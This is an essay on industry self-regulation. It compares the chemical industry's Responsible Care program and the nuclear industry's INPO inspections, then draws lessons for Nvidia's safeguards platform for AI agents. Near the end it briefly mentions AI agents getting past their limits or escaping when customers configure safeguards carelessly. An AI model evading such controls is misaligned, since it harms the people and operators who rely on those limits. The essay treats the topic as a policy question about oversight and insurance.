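By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in Responsible Care's original codes, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The program had not kept government regulation out for long. That year, the association announced a major overhaul that replaced the codes with a management system and required accredited outside auditors to certify it. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

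Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) later published their results for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, so that a new technology or regulation affecting both groups would not distort the result. Certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and also found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up.

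The auditors confirmed that a company had procedures for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass. An auditor under the Accord could also end up checking a company's procedures without requiring any particular result.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since argued that effective programs have impartial checks on compliance and pressure from outside the industry, which can come from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care added such checks in 2005, but its auditors had no emissions standard to enforce. The nuclear industry had both the checks and the outside pressure almost from the start.

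### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and also told the industry to police its own "standards of excellence". That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Around 2010, a typical team had 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants just for that inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant watching people work and about a month on preparation and review. The visiting engineers could spot shortcuts that an outsider might miss, and they took good ideas back to their own plants.

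The team then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear plant owners insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by its policyholders, who share its losses. The insurer is allowed to read the grades at INPO's office, and it charges highly rated plants less. No company has tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its coverage.

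*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Following INPO's advice may therefore also save a utility money directly, while installing a chimney filter often only costs a chemical company money.

Since the 1980s, emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants have become much rarer and workers' exposure to radiation has fallen, but it is hard to prove that INPO caused these improvements. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The evidence for INPO's success is therefore weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, even though INPO has the better reputation.

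### The regulator behind the institute

Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. In 1984 INPO began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where some employees slept on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix them despite letters and extra inspections, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in 1987. When the company submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

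Peer pressure had failed for more than two years before the government intervened. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book is the best-known study of INPO, later called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." According to King and Lenox's summary of his account, INPO also had fewer companies to manage than the chemical association, and those companies competed less because the government regulated their business. A company that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a careless competitor.

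James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the reasons the arrangement works, along with grades and insurance rates. Plant managers are likely to be more candid if their answers will not be made public. The drawback is that the public cannot check what INPO finds or how the plant's owner responds.

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, examined this problem. It found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not base regulatory action on them. However, the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. In the two years before the report, it had also dropped about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings, unlike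 the NRC's notices, were not published, so the public might not have learned of those problems. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already issued a warning.

In 1993 Public Citizen, a group opposed to nuclear power, compared INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones. The NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO had identified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Some of the omitted shortcomings may have been trivial, since INPO aims for a higher standard than the law requires.

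Camacho reports that in 2026 the NRC planned to reduce its inspections, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." Yet many of the startups designing new reactors had not joined INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program, only one belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, reasonably wanted to know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors before it committed fully. But the government would be relying more on INPO just as companies outside it entered the industry.

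### How voluntary action can forestall a law

Companies have a reason to regulate themselves if they expect a stricter law otherwise. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled this choice mathematically. First, companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law requiring more. If it does, both sides spend money on lobbying, which determines how strict the law is.

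A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, but winning it would cost 45 in time and money. The campaign would leave the public with

100 − 45 = 55

Now suppose the industry acts first and takes voluntary measures worth 60. A law would add only

100 − 60 = 40

This is less than the campaign's cost of 45, so no one campaigns. The public has 60 instead of 55, and the industry has avoided a stricter law. Both sides are better off, even though the industry acted only to protect itself.

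The result changes if the public overestimates what the industry has done. Suppose the measures look as if they are worth 60 but are really worth 30. The public still doesn't campaign, and it ends up with 30. If it had known the true value, it would have seen that a law could add 70, and a campaign costing 45 would have left it with 55.

The industry can also offer less when campaigning for a law costs the public more. If the campaign costs the public 45, the industry has to offer at least 55 to prevent a law, but if its lobbying raised that cost to 70, an offer of 30 would be enough. In the full model, companies likewise do less voluntarily as it becomes harder for the public to organize. Money spent opposing a law can therefore weaken voluntary safeguards as well.

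Maxwell and his coauthors tested the model on toxic chemical releases, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Releases fell more where the threat had grown. Conservation groups can also pressure companies through boycotts and publicity, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole effect. But the finding fits the other chemical studies, in which the industry became much cleaner while members of its voluntary program did no better than other companies.

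The model also assumes that companies cannot undo their voluntary measures once the threat of legislation is gone. This is realistic for equipment built into a factory, but much less so for a promise to the White House, which a company can abandon, or a software setting, which a customer can change in a minute.

### What carries over to Nvidia

Like the nuclear utilities, Nvidia could suffer from someone else's accident. If a disaster at one AI laboratory led governments to halt development everywhere, Nvidia would lose sales to nearly all its customers. It therefore has good reason to want safeguards throughout the industry. It also has reason to want legislators to think the existing safeguards are adequate. The example of 60 and 30 is relevant to this second motive.

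Outsiders can't yet tell which number is closer for Nvidia's agent platform. A list of its partners doesn't show which companies actually block an agent's violations, and a list of Responsible Care members has the same weakness. King and Lenox could check how members actually performed because federal law required every large plant to report its emissions. AI companies have no comparable duty to report how often their agents get past their limits.

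The comparison with chemical companies also fails because those companies ran their own plants and could cut pollution if they chose to, while Nvidia sells or gives away safeguards that other companies operate. Even if Nvidia built excellent tools and kept every promise it has made, a careless customer could still let an agent escape.

Nvidia also bears less of the cost when that happens. A utility pays for its own shutdowns and, through the mutual insurer, shares the cost of other utilities' accidents. Nvidia disclaims liability for OpenShell, which leaves much of the risk with its customers and with outsiders such as Hugging Face. An OpenShell failure would hurt Nvidia's reputation, but that is a weaker incentive than a $10 million bill.

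Nvidia, however, can profit from safety in a way that chemical companies could not. In the model, companies accept the cost of voluntary measures to avoid a law. For Nvidia, safeguards help sell chips, so it may offer more of them than it would need to prevent legislation. It might even welcome a law requiring AI developers to use such products, since the developers would pay for them.

Nvidia's closest counterpart in the nuclear industry is a reactor supplier. Eleven reactor suppliers take part in INPO's voluntary program, according to Camacho. But much of the assurance about a reactor comes from checks on the utility that runs it. The utility needs a federal license, INPO inspects its staff at work, and its insurer looks at INPO's grade. A hospital that installs OpenShell faces no equivalent checks on how it configures its agents. Insurers could provide such a check without a new law by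 charging less to customers who set OpenShell to block violations and let an inspector confirm it.
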